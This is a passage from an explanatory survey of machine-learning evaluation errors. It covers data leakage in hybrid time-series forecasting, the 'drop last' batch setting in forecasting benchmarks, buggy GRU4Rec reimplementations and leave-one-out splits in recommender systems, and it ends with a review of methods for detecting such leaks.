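A hybrid forecasting model first breaks a series into simpler components that add up to the original, such as a slow trend and faster fluctuations. A machine-learning model then forecasts from these components, which may be easier to predict than the raw series. Common decomposition methods are wavelet transforms, which compare the series with short waves of different lengths, and empirical mode decomposition, which repeatedly separates out the fastest remaining fluctuation.

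The value of a component at one moment usually depends on measurements from both before and after it. If researchers decompose the whole series and only then divide it into training and test parts, the components at the last observed moment contain later measurements. A three-point average shows how this works:

smooth[t] = (x[t−1] + x[t] + x[t+1]) / 3

remainder[t] = x[t] − smooth[t]

Suppose the first four values are 9, 12, 12 and 12, and the task is to forecast the fifth. In the last column, the program has only these four values, so it repeats the fourth in place of the missing fifth.

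| True fifth value | Smooth part and remainder at time 4, from the whole series | The same, from past values only |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14 and −2 | 12 and 0 |
| 6 | 10 and 2 | 12 and 0 |

A model that receives the leaky components can recover the answer exactly, because x[5] = 3 · smooth[4] − x[3] − x[4]. For the first row, this gives 42 − 24 = 18. On pure random noise, no valid forecast can do better on average than always predicting the mean, but a model with the leaky components could predict the next value perfectly. The early Trajectron++ code had the same flaw because it calculated speeds from whole tracks.

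Real transforms can use values from further ahead. Quilty's 2018 thesis, *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, gives an example with 32 values and a four-weight wavelet filter. By his formulas, the discrete wavelet transform, the most common choice in hydrology, computes the component at time 16 from the measurements at times 14 to 19. The à trous algorithm, another wavelet method, uses only the measurements at times 13 to 16.

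The à trous algorithm can still leak at the start of a series. No values come before the first measurement, so the standard formula uses values from the end of the series instead, and these may belong to the test period. With four weights, this affects the first three values of the finest component and more values of the coarser ones. Quilty's procedure avoids the affected values.

The error was widespread in hydrology. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017) warned in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform* that hybrid models built this way show falsely low prediction errors. Quilty found about 210 papers from 2003 to 2018 on wavelet forecasts of water resources. Of these, 191 used the discrete wavelet transform, which he considers impossible to correct for real forecasting. He says the faulty inputs can also make forecasts look worse than they should.

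Researchers in other fields made the same error. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 works from various disciplines in which researchers decomposed all their data before splitting it. *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that most of the literature on hybrid models follows this order. The error comes from the order of the steps, as it did when researchers filled in missing civil war data before the split.

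*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common pitfalls, also warns against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before the split. Rescaling is probably much less harmful than decomposition, as Sharma's and Roth's results suggest, because it leaks only summary figures such as the mean of all the data, while decomposition can leak individual future values.

### Valid decomposition and the case for hybrids

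A valid procedure decomposes only the measurements that a forecaster would have at the time. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a paper on forecasting electricity load, describes three ways to do this:

- decompose each input window separately
- decompose a longer stretch of past values and keep only the most recent part of each component
- extend the series with a simple model's forecast, so that the transform has values to work with at the end

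*VMDNet* (2025), also on electricity demand, takes the first approach. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) repeats the decomposition as each month's data arrives and takes the scaling and all model settings from the training data. It also includes a proof that this procedure keeps the value to be predicted out of the inputs.

A valid decomposition contains no information beyond the past values, so it can help only by making patterns easier to learn. This benefit is limited for linear models. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) examines DLinear, a model that splits each input window into a moving average and a remainder and applies a separate linear formula to each. The two formulas always combine into a single linear formula for the original values, so the split can affect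 training but not which forecasts the model can make.

The evidence on whether valid hybrids beat plain models is mixed. In Quilty's test on Montreal's daily water demand, his corrected wavelet models beat three kinds of model without wavelets, as well as a recent wavelet model based on a transform that needs future data. But Bašta (2018), in *Time series forecasting with a prior wavelet-based denoising step*, tested many ways of using wavelets to remove noise before forecasting, with several standard models on yearly series from the M3 forecasting competition. He found that this step generally wasn't worthwhile and advises against it. The two results are compatible because removing noise differs from forecasting from several components, and yearly series contain far fewer measurements than daily ones.

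The wind-speed paper also concludes that hybrids are generally more accurate and stable, but this conclusion is doubtful to the extent that it relies on studies the paper criticises for leakage. The size of the false gain depends on the transform and on how well the model uses the leaked information.

### How "drop last" changes the test

Researchers in long-term forecasting mostly use the same few datasets. Four of these, known together as ETT, record the loads and oil temperature of electricity transformers, and others cover electricity use, road traffic and weather. A test window consists of a stretch of past values, called the look-back, and the stretch to be predicted, called the horizon. The window moves forward one step at a time, so

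number of test windows = length of test period − horizon + 1

ETTh2, one of the hourly ETT datasets, has a test period of 2,880 hours, which gives 2,785 windows at a horizon of 96 hours. The program processes these windows in batches, and its "drop last" setting discards the last batch if it is incomplete, as it usually is. With a batch size of 32, the program fills 87 batches and drops 1 window. With a batch size of 128 it drops 97 windows, and with 512 it drops 225.

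The setting had a reasonable purpose, because many programs weighted every batch's error equally when averaging, which gives a small last batch too much weight, as *XCTFormer* (2026) explains. In the example with a batch size of 32, the one leftover window would count as much as 32 others. The better solution is to keep every window and weight each batch by its size.

In *TFB*, a benchmark for forecasting methods, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed how much the setting matters by testing three models on ETTh2 with "drop last" on and changing the batch size. PatchTST and FEDformer are transformers (networks based on attention). The scores are mean squared errors (MSE), so lower is better. The second column assumes the 336-hour horizon from their worked example, which gives 2,545 windows.

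| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

FEDformer is the best model on the full test set, but PatchTST overtakes it at a batch size of 64. Every model's error falls as the batch size grows, because the dropped windows, which come at the end of the test period, are unusually hard to predict. If Qiu and colleagues tested the same trained models at every batch size, the last 113 windows had an average error of about 1.40 for PatchTST, 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer, so dropping them helped PatchTST most.

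The distortion is worse when methods use different batch sizes. PatchTST with a batch size of 512 would appear to beat FEDformer with a batch size of 1 by 0.064 MSE, although it is really 0.008 behind. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, question whether reducing MSE by 0.003 meaningfully improves a forecast. Batch size alone changed PatchTST's MSE by 24 times that amount.

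### An inherited setting

The error spread because many later projects built on the code of Informer, a 2021 forecasting model. *SparseTSF* (2024), which presents a model with fewer than 1,000 parameters, includes results from before and after the correction. These are its average MSEs over four horizons, with a look-back of 720 steps.

| Dataset | With windows dropped | With all windows |
|---|---|---|
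| ETTh1 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| ETTh2 | 0.319 | 0.344 |
| Electricity | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| Traffic | 0.405 | 0.412 |

Two of the paper's uncorrected scores for the same setting differ by 0.011, and only the change on ETTh2 is clearly larger than that. Two competitors, FITS and PatchTST, had corrected scores of 0.335 and 0.343 on ETTh2. SparseTSF ranks third in a table of corrected scores, but it would rank first if the table used its old score.

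Such mixtures are still easy to produce. *PSformer* (2024) reports the "drop last" fault in the code of three competitors: PatchTST, PDF and Time-LLM. Its developers reran the first two but copied Time-LLM's scores from the original paper. In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked 16 official repositories and found that six still drop test windows by default: RTSF, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. xPatch's developers kept the setting deliberately, for comparability with the published scores of older methods, and provide separate results without it. A seventh, S-Mamba, also has the setting on but drops no windows because it tests with a batch size of 1.

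### Look-back length

Models also need a suitable amount of past data. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the published results of CycleNet, a model designed for repeating patterns, and found that its MSE on the Traffic data fell from 0.486 to 0.406 when the look-back grew from 96 to 720 hours. Traffic follows a weekly cycle of 168 hours, which a 96-hour look-back cannot cover. A longer look-back is not always better, however, as CycleNet did best on ETTh1 with 336 hours.

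Many papers set the look-back to 96 for every model, which favours models that work well with short histories. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, show that the best length depends on whether a model predicts each series, or channel, from its own past (channel-independent) or combines information from all channels (channel-dependent). A look-back of 96 was best for channel-independent models in only 11% of cases, whereas channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 in 55% of cases. Fixing the length at 96 therefore tends to understate the performance of channel-independent baselines.

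Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the look-back length and other settings for each model on validation data, kept all test windows and averaged results over five random seeds. Across seven standard datasets, the channel-independent version of PatchTST had an average rank of 2.14, the best of ten model versions. PatchTST is older than several of the models it beat, including iTransformer and TimeMixer. DLinear had an average rank of 5.43, ahead of iTransformer at 5.86.

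### No overall winner

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared five leading models on 14 datasets. They trained more than 3,500 networks, gave each model the same budget for tuning its settings, including the look-back window, and ran the chosen settings with three random seeds. The paper that introduced TimeMixer, one of the five models, had claimed the lowest MSE in 93.8% of tests with shared settings, and the paper that introduced TimeXer, another of the five, had claimed it in 85.7%.

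These advantages largely disappeared in the new comparison. If the five models were equally accurate, each would have an average MSE rank of 3. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer averaged 2.93, TimeMixer 3.00 and DLinear 3.21.

iTransformer still appeared to be the clear winner on average MSE, but only because it did far better than the other models on a single dataset, MotorImagery. The next table leaves out TimeMixer, which failed to train properly in at least one run.

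| Model | Average MSE, all 14 datasets | Average MSE without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The choice of forecast horizons also changed which model won. Brigato and colleagues took six of the datasets and left out one of the four usual horizons at a time. TimeXer won when they left out 96 or 192, DLinear won when they left out 336, and iTransformer won when they left out 720. The way a paper counts datasets can also change the result. iTransformer's share of wins rose from 33.3% to 71.4% when its developers counted the four ETT datasets as one.

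The later journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks on 14 datasets. It again concludes that small changes to the setup can overturn claims of progress.

PatchTST's clearer lead in the study by Abdelmalak and colleagues does not necessarily contradict this, because four of their seven datasets were from ETT and they allowed look-backs of up to 720 steps, while Brigato and colleagues stopped at 512. Both studies undermine the claim that each new design has been better than the last.

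### Where newer designs help

Even without an overall winner, some models do better than others on particular datasets. In the TFB tests, vector autoregression, a decades-old statistical method, had an MSE of 0.462 on stock-market data, compared with 0.522 for the best of four newer methods. But on weekly flu data, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.835, compared with 1.012 for vector autoregression. Qiu and colleagues conclude that transformers do better than linear models on data with strong seasonal or nonlinear patterns. Brigato and colleagues doubt that such characteristics can guide the choice of model, because their five models performed so similarly.

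The strongest evidence for more complex designs comes from simulated data. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested models on six chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which each channel influences the others. Channel-dependent versions beat channel-independent ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, compared with only 7 of 28 on the standard datasets. DLinear's errors were 45 to 118% higher than those of Crossformer, a transformer that combines channels.

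Most of that gap remains when Crossformer processes each channel separately. This channel-independent version also beat DLinear easily on all six systems, and combining channels lowered Crossformer's error by only 0.2 to 8.5%. The results are better evidence for flexible, nonlinear models than for channel dependence. They also come from systems that follow exact equations, so they may not carry over to noisy measurements.

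Some real data also supports this. In a comparison on Traffic with a 720-hour look-back for every model, PhaseFormer, a small model that uses attention to link different times of day, had an MSE of 0.386. PatchTST had 0.394, and three small linear models had between 0.410 and 0.418. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that a simplified linear model did almost as well on Traffic as an unrestricted one, so they attribute the linear models' higher error to linearity itself. However, PhaseFormer's developers ran the comparison, and Ait Yahia and colleagues could not determine which version of PhaseFormer produced its Traffic scores.

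## Recommender systems: rewritten baselines that were too weak

Faulty code can also make a baseline score too low, which makes every new method compared with it look better than it should. GAT scored too low because researchers had given it only part of the graph. In research on recommender systems, which suggest products, films or songs, one cause is faulty reimplementations. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) audited six reimplementations of GRU4Rec, a popular baseline. None was complete, most had bugs, and one scored up to 99% lower than the official code.

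### GRU4Rec and its task

GRU4Rec predicts the next item in a session, such as the next product a person will view during a visit to an online shop. After each view, it ranks the whole catalogue by how likely each item is to come next. Recall@20 is the share of cases in which the item actually viewed next is in the top 20. MRR@20 also takes the item's rank into account by averaging 1 divided by that rank, so first place counts as 1, fourth place as 0.25, and anything below 20th place as 0.

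The network reads a session one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Each item has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. To score an item, the network multiplies the entries of its embedding by those of the summary and adds up the results. Four other features matter for the audit:

- The program trains on many sessions in parallel. When one ends, another takes its place and the program resets the summary to zero.
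- Scoring the whole catalogue at every training step would be slow, so the program compares the right item with a sample of wrong ones. It uses the right items of the other sessions in the batch and draws extra items for all of them to share. This is called negative sampling.
- Users can choose between two main losses. Cross-entropy is the −ln *p* loss used for language models, and BPR-max pushes the right item's score above those of the sampled items.
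- The network can use one shared set of embeddings both for reading the session and for scoring items.

Hidasi and colleagues introduced GRU4Rec in 2015 and improved it in 2017. They wrote the official code in Theano, a framework its developers have since abandoned, so other researchers had good reason to rewrite GRU4Rec in PyTorch or TensorFlow.

### Separating bugs from missing features

A rewritten version can score badly because of bugs or because it lacks some of the original's features. To separate the two causes, Hidasi and Czapp ran the following on five datasets of online shopping sessions:

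- each rewritten version as published, with only the faults repaired that almost any user would notice
- the same version with more of its bugs fixed, but no features added
- the official code, limited to the features that the rewritten version has
- the official code with all its features

They trained on earlier sessions and tested on the last day or week, so the test had no future leakage. The total loss then splits into two factors:

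published version / full official = (published version / limited official) × (limited official / full official)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of bugs, and the second measures the effect of missing features. On the Coveo dataset, for example, the GRU4Rec_Tensorflow version had a recall@20 of 0.0375, compared with 0.2001 for the limited official code and 0.2947 for the full official code. The missing features therefore cut the score to 68% of the full code's, and the bugs cut it to 19% of what remained, leaving 13%. Fixing the bugs raised the score to 0.1951, close to that of the limited official code.

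In their conference slides, Hidasi and Czapp give the median losses for five versions. The figures match their MRR@20 results. The medians in a row can come from different datasets, so they do not multiply exactly.

| Version | Loss from bugs | Loss from missing features | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 81% | 47% | 89% |
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 56% | 46% | 76% |
| Recpack | 21% | 8% | 30% |
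| KerasGRU4Rec | 10% | 12% | 21% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 1% | 6% | 8% |

Across all datasets and both measures, the published version of GRU4Rec_Tensorflow scored 43 to 94% below the full official code, and the fixed version scored 32 to 67% below it. Most of the remaining gap came from missing features, namely extra negative samples, the BPR-max loss and shared embeddings.

The two worst versions each had more than 200 stars on GitHub. Torch-GRU4Rec, which was less popular, needed only a typo fixed before it ran. Its main weakness was that it lacked shared embeddings, as did all the other versions.

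### Two of the bugs

GRU4Rec_Tensorflow barely learned on some datasets because of a wrong starting value. It trains with Adagrad, a method that takes smaller steps for weights that have already changed a lot:

step = learning rate × g / √(s + G)

*g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to the weight. *G* is the sum of all squared gradients so far, including the current one, and *s* is a starting value that should be close to zero. If the first gradient is 0.01, the first step equals the learning rate when *s* = 0 but is only 3% as large when *s* = 0.1.

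The effect fades as *G* grows, so it should do the most harm on small datasets, where each weight gets fewer updates. Consistent with this, the published program lost 43% and 61% of its recall on the two datasets with tens of millions of events, and 87 to 94% on the three with at most 1.4 million. The starting value may not explain all of the loss, because Hidasi and Czapp's fix also removed learning-rate decay, which the original does not have.

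GRU4REC-pytorch applied the softmax function twice, and the second application flattens the probabilities from the first. Suppose the first softmax correctly gives one of 100 items a probability of 1 and the others 0. The second turns the 1 into *e* / (*e* + 99), or 2.7%. The loss is therefore high even for a perfect prediction, and better predictions can't reduce it much. With this and other bugs in the cross-entropy version, recall@20 on Diginetica, another of the datasets, was 0.0457, compared with 0.4874 for the official code. Fixing the bugs raised recall to 0.2862.

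### A different algorithm with the same name

The sixth version is part of Microsoft Recommenders, a popular collection of algorithms. According to Hidasi and Czapp, it shares only the name and the GRU layers (the part that keeps the running summary) with the original. It also takes item categories as input and scores items with an additional network that must process each session-item pair separately. This is so slow that the collection's example ranks only 50 items. They left this version out of their measurements because it is a different algorithm.

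The Microsoft Recommenders documentation page *Source code for recommenders.models.deeprec.models.sequential.gru4rec* calls the model GRU4Rec and cites the original paper, so a researcher could report a score for "GRU4Rec" without having run the original model.

### An audit by the method's own author

Hidasi is the lead author of GRU4Rec, and Czapp is his colleague at Gravity R&D, which builds recommender systems. Both have an interest in showing that GRU4Rec is better than its published scores suggest. In the official GRU4Rec repository, Hidasi tells researchers to avoid unofficial versions and requires a licence for commercial use.

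This matters little for the bugs, which anyone can check in the public code, but more for the losses from missing features, which depend on how Hidasi and Czapp chose the settings. They tuned the full official code in 200 trials per dataset and reused those settings for the other versions, as far as those versions supported them. For the RetailRocket dataset, the repository recommends batches of 80 sessions with 2,048 extra negative samples. With these settings, a version without extra samples would compare each correct item with only 79 others. Larger batches would probably improve that version's score, so the audit may overstate the loss from missing features.

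The settings may also explain why fixing Recpack's bugs lowered its recall@20 on Coveo from 0.2091 to 0.1536 with the BPR-max loss.

Researchers without this conflict of interest found similar faults in another baseline, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). This older, simpler method learns one list of numbers for each user and each item. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) found that some public versions of BPR performed up to 50% worse than the original. Their tuned version beat Mult-VAE, a newer neural network, by 10% on the Million Song Dataset.

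That comparison probably favours BPR. Milogradskii and colleagues trained over 1,000 BPR models per dataset to find good features and settings, but varied only the learning rate and training length for Mult-VAE. They also gave BPR a better way of choosing negative samples, which its inventors had published after the original method. EASE, a simple linear model, still beat both.

Nobody knows how many published rankings the faulty GRU4Rec versions changed, because most papers don't identify the version used, but the effect could be large. On Diginetica, a new method with a recall@20 of 0.30 would score ten times as high as GRU4Rec_Tensorflow as published (0.0284) but far below the official code (0.4874). The gap formula describes this case, in which an understated baseline makes a worse method look better.

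Hidasi and Czapp have released PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of GRU4Rec that they checked against the original. *Augment or Not?* (2025), a comparison of recommenders based on language models, used the official PyTorch version. However, it replaced GRU4Rec's step-by-step test with leave-one-out testing, which often causes future leakage.

### Splits that let models train on later events

In leave-one-out testing, researchers hold back each user's last event for the test and train on everything else. This keeps a user's own later events out of the training data, but not those of other users. Suppose Ana's last purchase was in March 2020, and Ben, who has similar tastes, kept buying until 2023. To predict Ana's purchase, the model can learn from what Ben bought up to three years later, including products that did not exist in March 2020. Random splits have the same fault and can also reveal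 a user's own later events. Splitting the data at one fixed date for all users prevents both problems.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured how data leakage affects four common baselines (BPR, NeuMF, SASRec and LightGCN). They took ten years of data from each of four datasets and tested on users whose last event was in year 5. They first trained the models on data up to the end of that year, then added the later years one at a time, keeping the test events the same.

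When Ji and colleagues added later years to the training data, all four models recommended items that did not yet exist. On Amazon-music, with all ten years included, these made up 1,980 of SASRec's 16,580 recommendations, or 12%. Such recommendations can never be right, so the leak can also lower a score. The share of test events with the right item in the top 20 rose by 40 to 66% for NeuMF on Amazon-music, depending on how many years were added. For BPR on Yelp, the change ranged from −18% to +9%.

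The table lists the models from best to worst.

| Dataset | Trained up to year 5 | Trained up to year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M | SASRec, BPR, NeuMF, LightGCN | SASRec, LightGCN, NeuMF, BPR |
| Yelp | LightGCN, SASRec, BPR, NeuMF | LightGCN, BPR, SASRec, NeuMF |
| Amazon-music | LightGCN, BPR, SASRec, NeuMF | BPR, LightGCN, NeuMF, SASRec |
| Amazon-electronic | LightGCN, BPR, NeuMF, SASRec | LightGCN, SASRec, BPR, NeuMF |

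The models' ranking changed on every dataset, but the top model changed only on Amazon-music. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the two Amazon test sets had only 829 and 652 events. The added years also gave the models much more data, six times as much on Amazon-music, so part of the gain there may come from the amount of data rather than knowledge of the future. The first run also had some leakage, because it included other users' events from later in year 5.

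In a companion paper, *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), Hidasi and Czapp looked at pairs of items that users viewed consecutively. On two of three shopping datasets, more of the test pairs also appeared in the training data under leave-one-out than under a split by date. This overlap makes the test easier than real use. The exception was a dataset that covers only 18 days, too short for habits to change much. Hidasi and Czapp did not measure whether this leak changed any rankings.

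A different flaw, which is not a leak, did reverse some comparisons. To save time, many researchers rank the right item against only 100 random wrong ones instead of the whole catalogue. Suppose a model ranks the right item 1,490th out of 10,000. On average, only about 15 of the 100 sampled items would rank above it, so it would usually reach the top 20. On the Coveo dataset, one model beat another by 8.1% in recall@20 with the full catalogue but trailed it by 4.7% with 100 sampled items. On the Rees46 dataset, a 49.5% lead in recall@1 became a 1.6% deficit.

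### Newer tests of leave-one-out

Leave-one-out splitting remains common. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, found it in 77.3% of 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on recommenders that use the order of events. *SplitLight* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting datasets, reports that leave-one-out leaks later events into training for most test cases.

Gusak and colleagues trained about 320 versions of three models on each of eight datasets, varying the settings. For a realistic reference test, they split the data at a fixed date and predicted every later event in turn. They then compared the rankings of the versions under other tests with the ranking under this one, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

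| Test | Average correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Fixed date, one random later event per user | 0.91 |
| Fixed date, each user's last event | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 |
| Fixed date, all later events predicted at once | 0.43 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.71 means that about 86% of version pairs are in the same order. Removing the leak is not enough. The test in the last row has no future leakage, but it agrees least with the reference because its task is different.

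When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out gave rankings close to the reference. The leak may therefore matter more for choosing settings than for comparing well-tuned models. GRU4Rec often ranked near the bottom, but Gusak and colleagues used a version from a co-author's repository instead of the official code, so its low rank is weak evidence against the original.

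*An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tests a simple graph-based rule against trained recommenders and finds that its main result does not depend on the leak. With a split at a fixed date, the rule had the highest recall@10 on five of six datasets, consistent with its leave-one-out results. The trained models did better only on the MovieLens data. On the other five datasets, a comparison without this baseline would have overstated the trained models' progress, even with a clean split.

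## How the leaks were found and what a fair correction requires

The table lists eleven of the errors described so far. Lower scores are better for Trajectron++ and PatchTST, and higher scores are better for the rest. The errors that affected GAT, PatchTST and GRU4Rec_Tensorflow also distorted comparisons, though they were not leaks.

| Case | Where the error was | What exposed it | Score before and after | Did the ranking change? | Who corrected the record |
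|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, pedestrians | Calculation of the inputs | A rerun with unexpected scores, then reading the code | 0.19 → 0.31 m | Yes, it fell behind six newer methods | Users and developers of later methods |
| Zamba2 and Nemotron-H | Rewritten code in a shared library | Changing the last token | Not measured | Unknown | Outside researchers, who proposed a fix |
| Random forest, civil war | Filling of missing values | Reading the code | AUC 0.94 → 0.64 | Yes, from first to second | Outside researchers |
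| MAGNN, Last.fm | Test batches with only one kind of answer | Reading the code, then shuffling the test pairs | AUC 98.91% → 71.49% | Probably, but only MAGNN's score was corrected | Developers of a rival network |
| GAT, DBLP | A baseline with only part of the graph | Rerunning it on the whole graph | Macro-F1 91.05 → 94.40 | Yes, it overtook MAGNN | Developers of a rival network |
| FSGNN, squirrel | Duplicates in the data | Inspecting the data | 68.9% → 35.9% | Yes, from first to tenth | Outside researchers |
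| MIST + MolForge | A reused encoder | Changing the batch size | 31.75% → 3.29% | Little change among generators | A team that included the encoder's developers |
| DreaMS + ChemBERTa | Text format of the right answers | Ranking candidates without the spectrum | 82.41% → 6.70% | Yes, from first to last | A team that included the benchmark's makers |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | Later code changes in the test environment | Records of agents' runs | 57.45% → 50.58% | Unknown | Outside researchers |
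| PatchTST, ETTh2 | Test code that dropped data | Changing the batch size | MSE 0.348 → 0.420 | Yes, from first to second | Makers of a new benchmark |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow, Coveo | Bugs in a rewritten version | Comparing it with the official code | Recall 0.0375 → 0.1951 | Unknown | The method's main developer and a colleague |

We can't tell from these cases how often a correction changes a ranking, because people probably check surprising results most closely and publish the corrections that matter most. The people who found the errors mostly wanted to reuse or beat a method, so they had to run its code. Reading the paper is rarely enough to find such errors. Kapoor and Narayanan write on their Princeton University project website that nobody could have caught the civil war errors by reading the papers.

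### What each check can find

Every check misses some kinds of error, so an audit needs more than one.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The exact faulty step | Faults in the data or in a trained checkpoint |
| Rerunning the code unchanged | Scores that the published code does not produce | Any leak in that code, because the rerun repeats it |
| Rewriting the code from the paper | Differences between the described method and the code | Leaks in the data or in the described procedure |
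| Changing the batch order or size | Scores that depend on which examples the program processes together, and dropped test data | Leaks within a single example |
| Altering or deleting the future | Any route from later data to earlier inputs or predictions | Duplicates, and test data used in training |
| Hiding the input | Clues to the answer elsewhere in the task | Leaks that work through the hidden input |
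| Comparing with a trivial baseline | Tests that a model can pass without the intended skill | The cause, and leaks too subtle for the baseline to use |

Changing the batch size takes little effort and no knowledge of the subject, but it may leave the cause unclear, as it did for the MIST checkpoint.

The most direct way to check a forecasting model for leakage is to delete all data from after the prediction time and see whether the model's inputs change. *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancer becomes resistant to the drug osimertinib, includes an automatic test that builds the inputs twice, once with the program's own date filter and once with every record from after the start of treatment deleted, and checks that the two sets are identical. The same test would have exposed the leak in the early Trajectron++ code. In the example of the walker who stops, deleting the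 future positions changes the last speed from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second. The prefix-invariance test applies the same idea inside a language model.

The check works only if the dates are right. If someone edits a record after the outcome but the record keeps its original date, the later information stays in both sets of inputs. Many web pages in the forecasting tests had this problem.

Some checks for ordinary tables can run automatically. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, uses three:

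- No single numeric column may predict defaults with an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05. A very low AUC is as suspicious as a very high one, because reversing the ranking makes it nearly perfect.
- The correlation between a row's position in the file and the outcome must be below 0.1. Otherwise a model could learn from the order of the rows.
- A program scans the original file for outcomes that follow from a simple rule, before anyone removes columns.

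Each check comes with one test that recreates the leak it should catch and another that must not trigger it. These tests show that the check works. Kim and colleagues planted faults in language models for a similar purpose. However, the thresholds catch only blatant leaks. Most of the leaks in Sharma's experiments added less than 3 points of AUC and could easily go undetected.

A trivial baseline can show that a whole benchmark is unsound. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) examines a popular test for programs that search for drug molecules. A simple rule that memorises known molecules, with no learning, beat the leading models. The audit also found close relatives of the molecules that models use as search queries. This leak affects even models that never trained on the benchmark, so clean training data doesn't rule it out.

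### Model info sheets and static analysis

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a model info sheet, a 21-question form, for any scientific claim based on a model's performance. In their answers, researchers have to argue that the test data stayed separate from the training data throughout, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represents the cases the claim is about. They can justify similar inputs as a group instead of one by one. Journals could ask for the form when a paper doesn't explain how its authors built the model.

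Kapoor and Narayanan found that the form would have detected every leak in the four faulty civil war papers. This is a weak test, because they had designed the form and already knew the errors. It does not show whether the original researchers would have answered correctly, or how often the form raises false alarms. A researcher who believes that filling in missing values is harmless may report a clean split in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a wrong answer could falsely reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Even so, reviewers can challenge a specific false answer more easily than an omission.

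Static analysis takes less effort from the researcher. A program reads the code without running it and traces where the data goes. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues used this approach in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) to check more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Their program looks for overlap between training and test data, processing steps that use both, and repeated use of the test data. For example, it can report the line where the code rescales a whole table before splitting it.

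Such a tool works for errors that follow a standard pattern in the code. It can't detect duplicates in a data file or faults in a checkpoint. A warning also doesn't show how much the leak affects the results, so an auditor still has to correct the code and compare the scores.

MassSpecGym v1.5, by Liu and colleagues, includes a workflow in which AI agents audit new methods and help maintain the leaderboard. An agent could check details that a fixed program has no rule for, such as where an imported encoder came from. It could also miss errors or report false ones, so it too needs to be tested with planted faults.

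### How common the errors are

The most widely cited figure, 294 affected papers in 17 fields, comes from 22 earlier reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected. Each field has its own terms for these errors, which makes a complete search difficult, so they did not draw a systematic sample. They call the figure a lower bound and note that most of the reviews examined only the papers, not their code.

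By May 2024, the project website at Princeton University listed 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. Of the 354 added papers, 156 come from a single review of research on law, so the longer list doesn't mean that leaks had become twice as common. Among reviews that list both the papers examined and the papers with errors, the share with errors ranges from 15% (18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging) to 100% (all 17 in a review of satellite imaging). These shares can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the list includes only reviews that found problems.

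A random sample is better evidence for a single field. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined research that tries to predict which parts of a program contain faults. They randomly chose about 20 papers from each year from 2019 to 2023, or 101 of an estimated 1,585. They found no test on unseen data in 24 papers and could not tell whether there was one in 7 more. If the sample is representative, the share of all the papers with no such test is probably between 17 and 33%.

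That share covers only the first type of leak in the earlier table, a missing test set. A paper passed if it used any recognised way of testing on unseen data, even a random split that mixes old and new versions of a program. Destefanis and colleagues reviewed the papers rather than the code, so they could not have found an error like the one in Trajectron++. Some of the 24 teams may have tested their models properly but not reported it. The number of problems per paper did not fall over the five years.

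Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports on an audit of 51 datasets. The audit found that many of the most widely used drug-discovery benchmarks have faults, such as conflicting labels and leaks between training and test data, that can change which algorithm seems best. The audit counted datasets rather than papers, and one faulty dataset can affect every paper that uses it.

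### Whether shared code and data help

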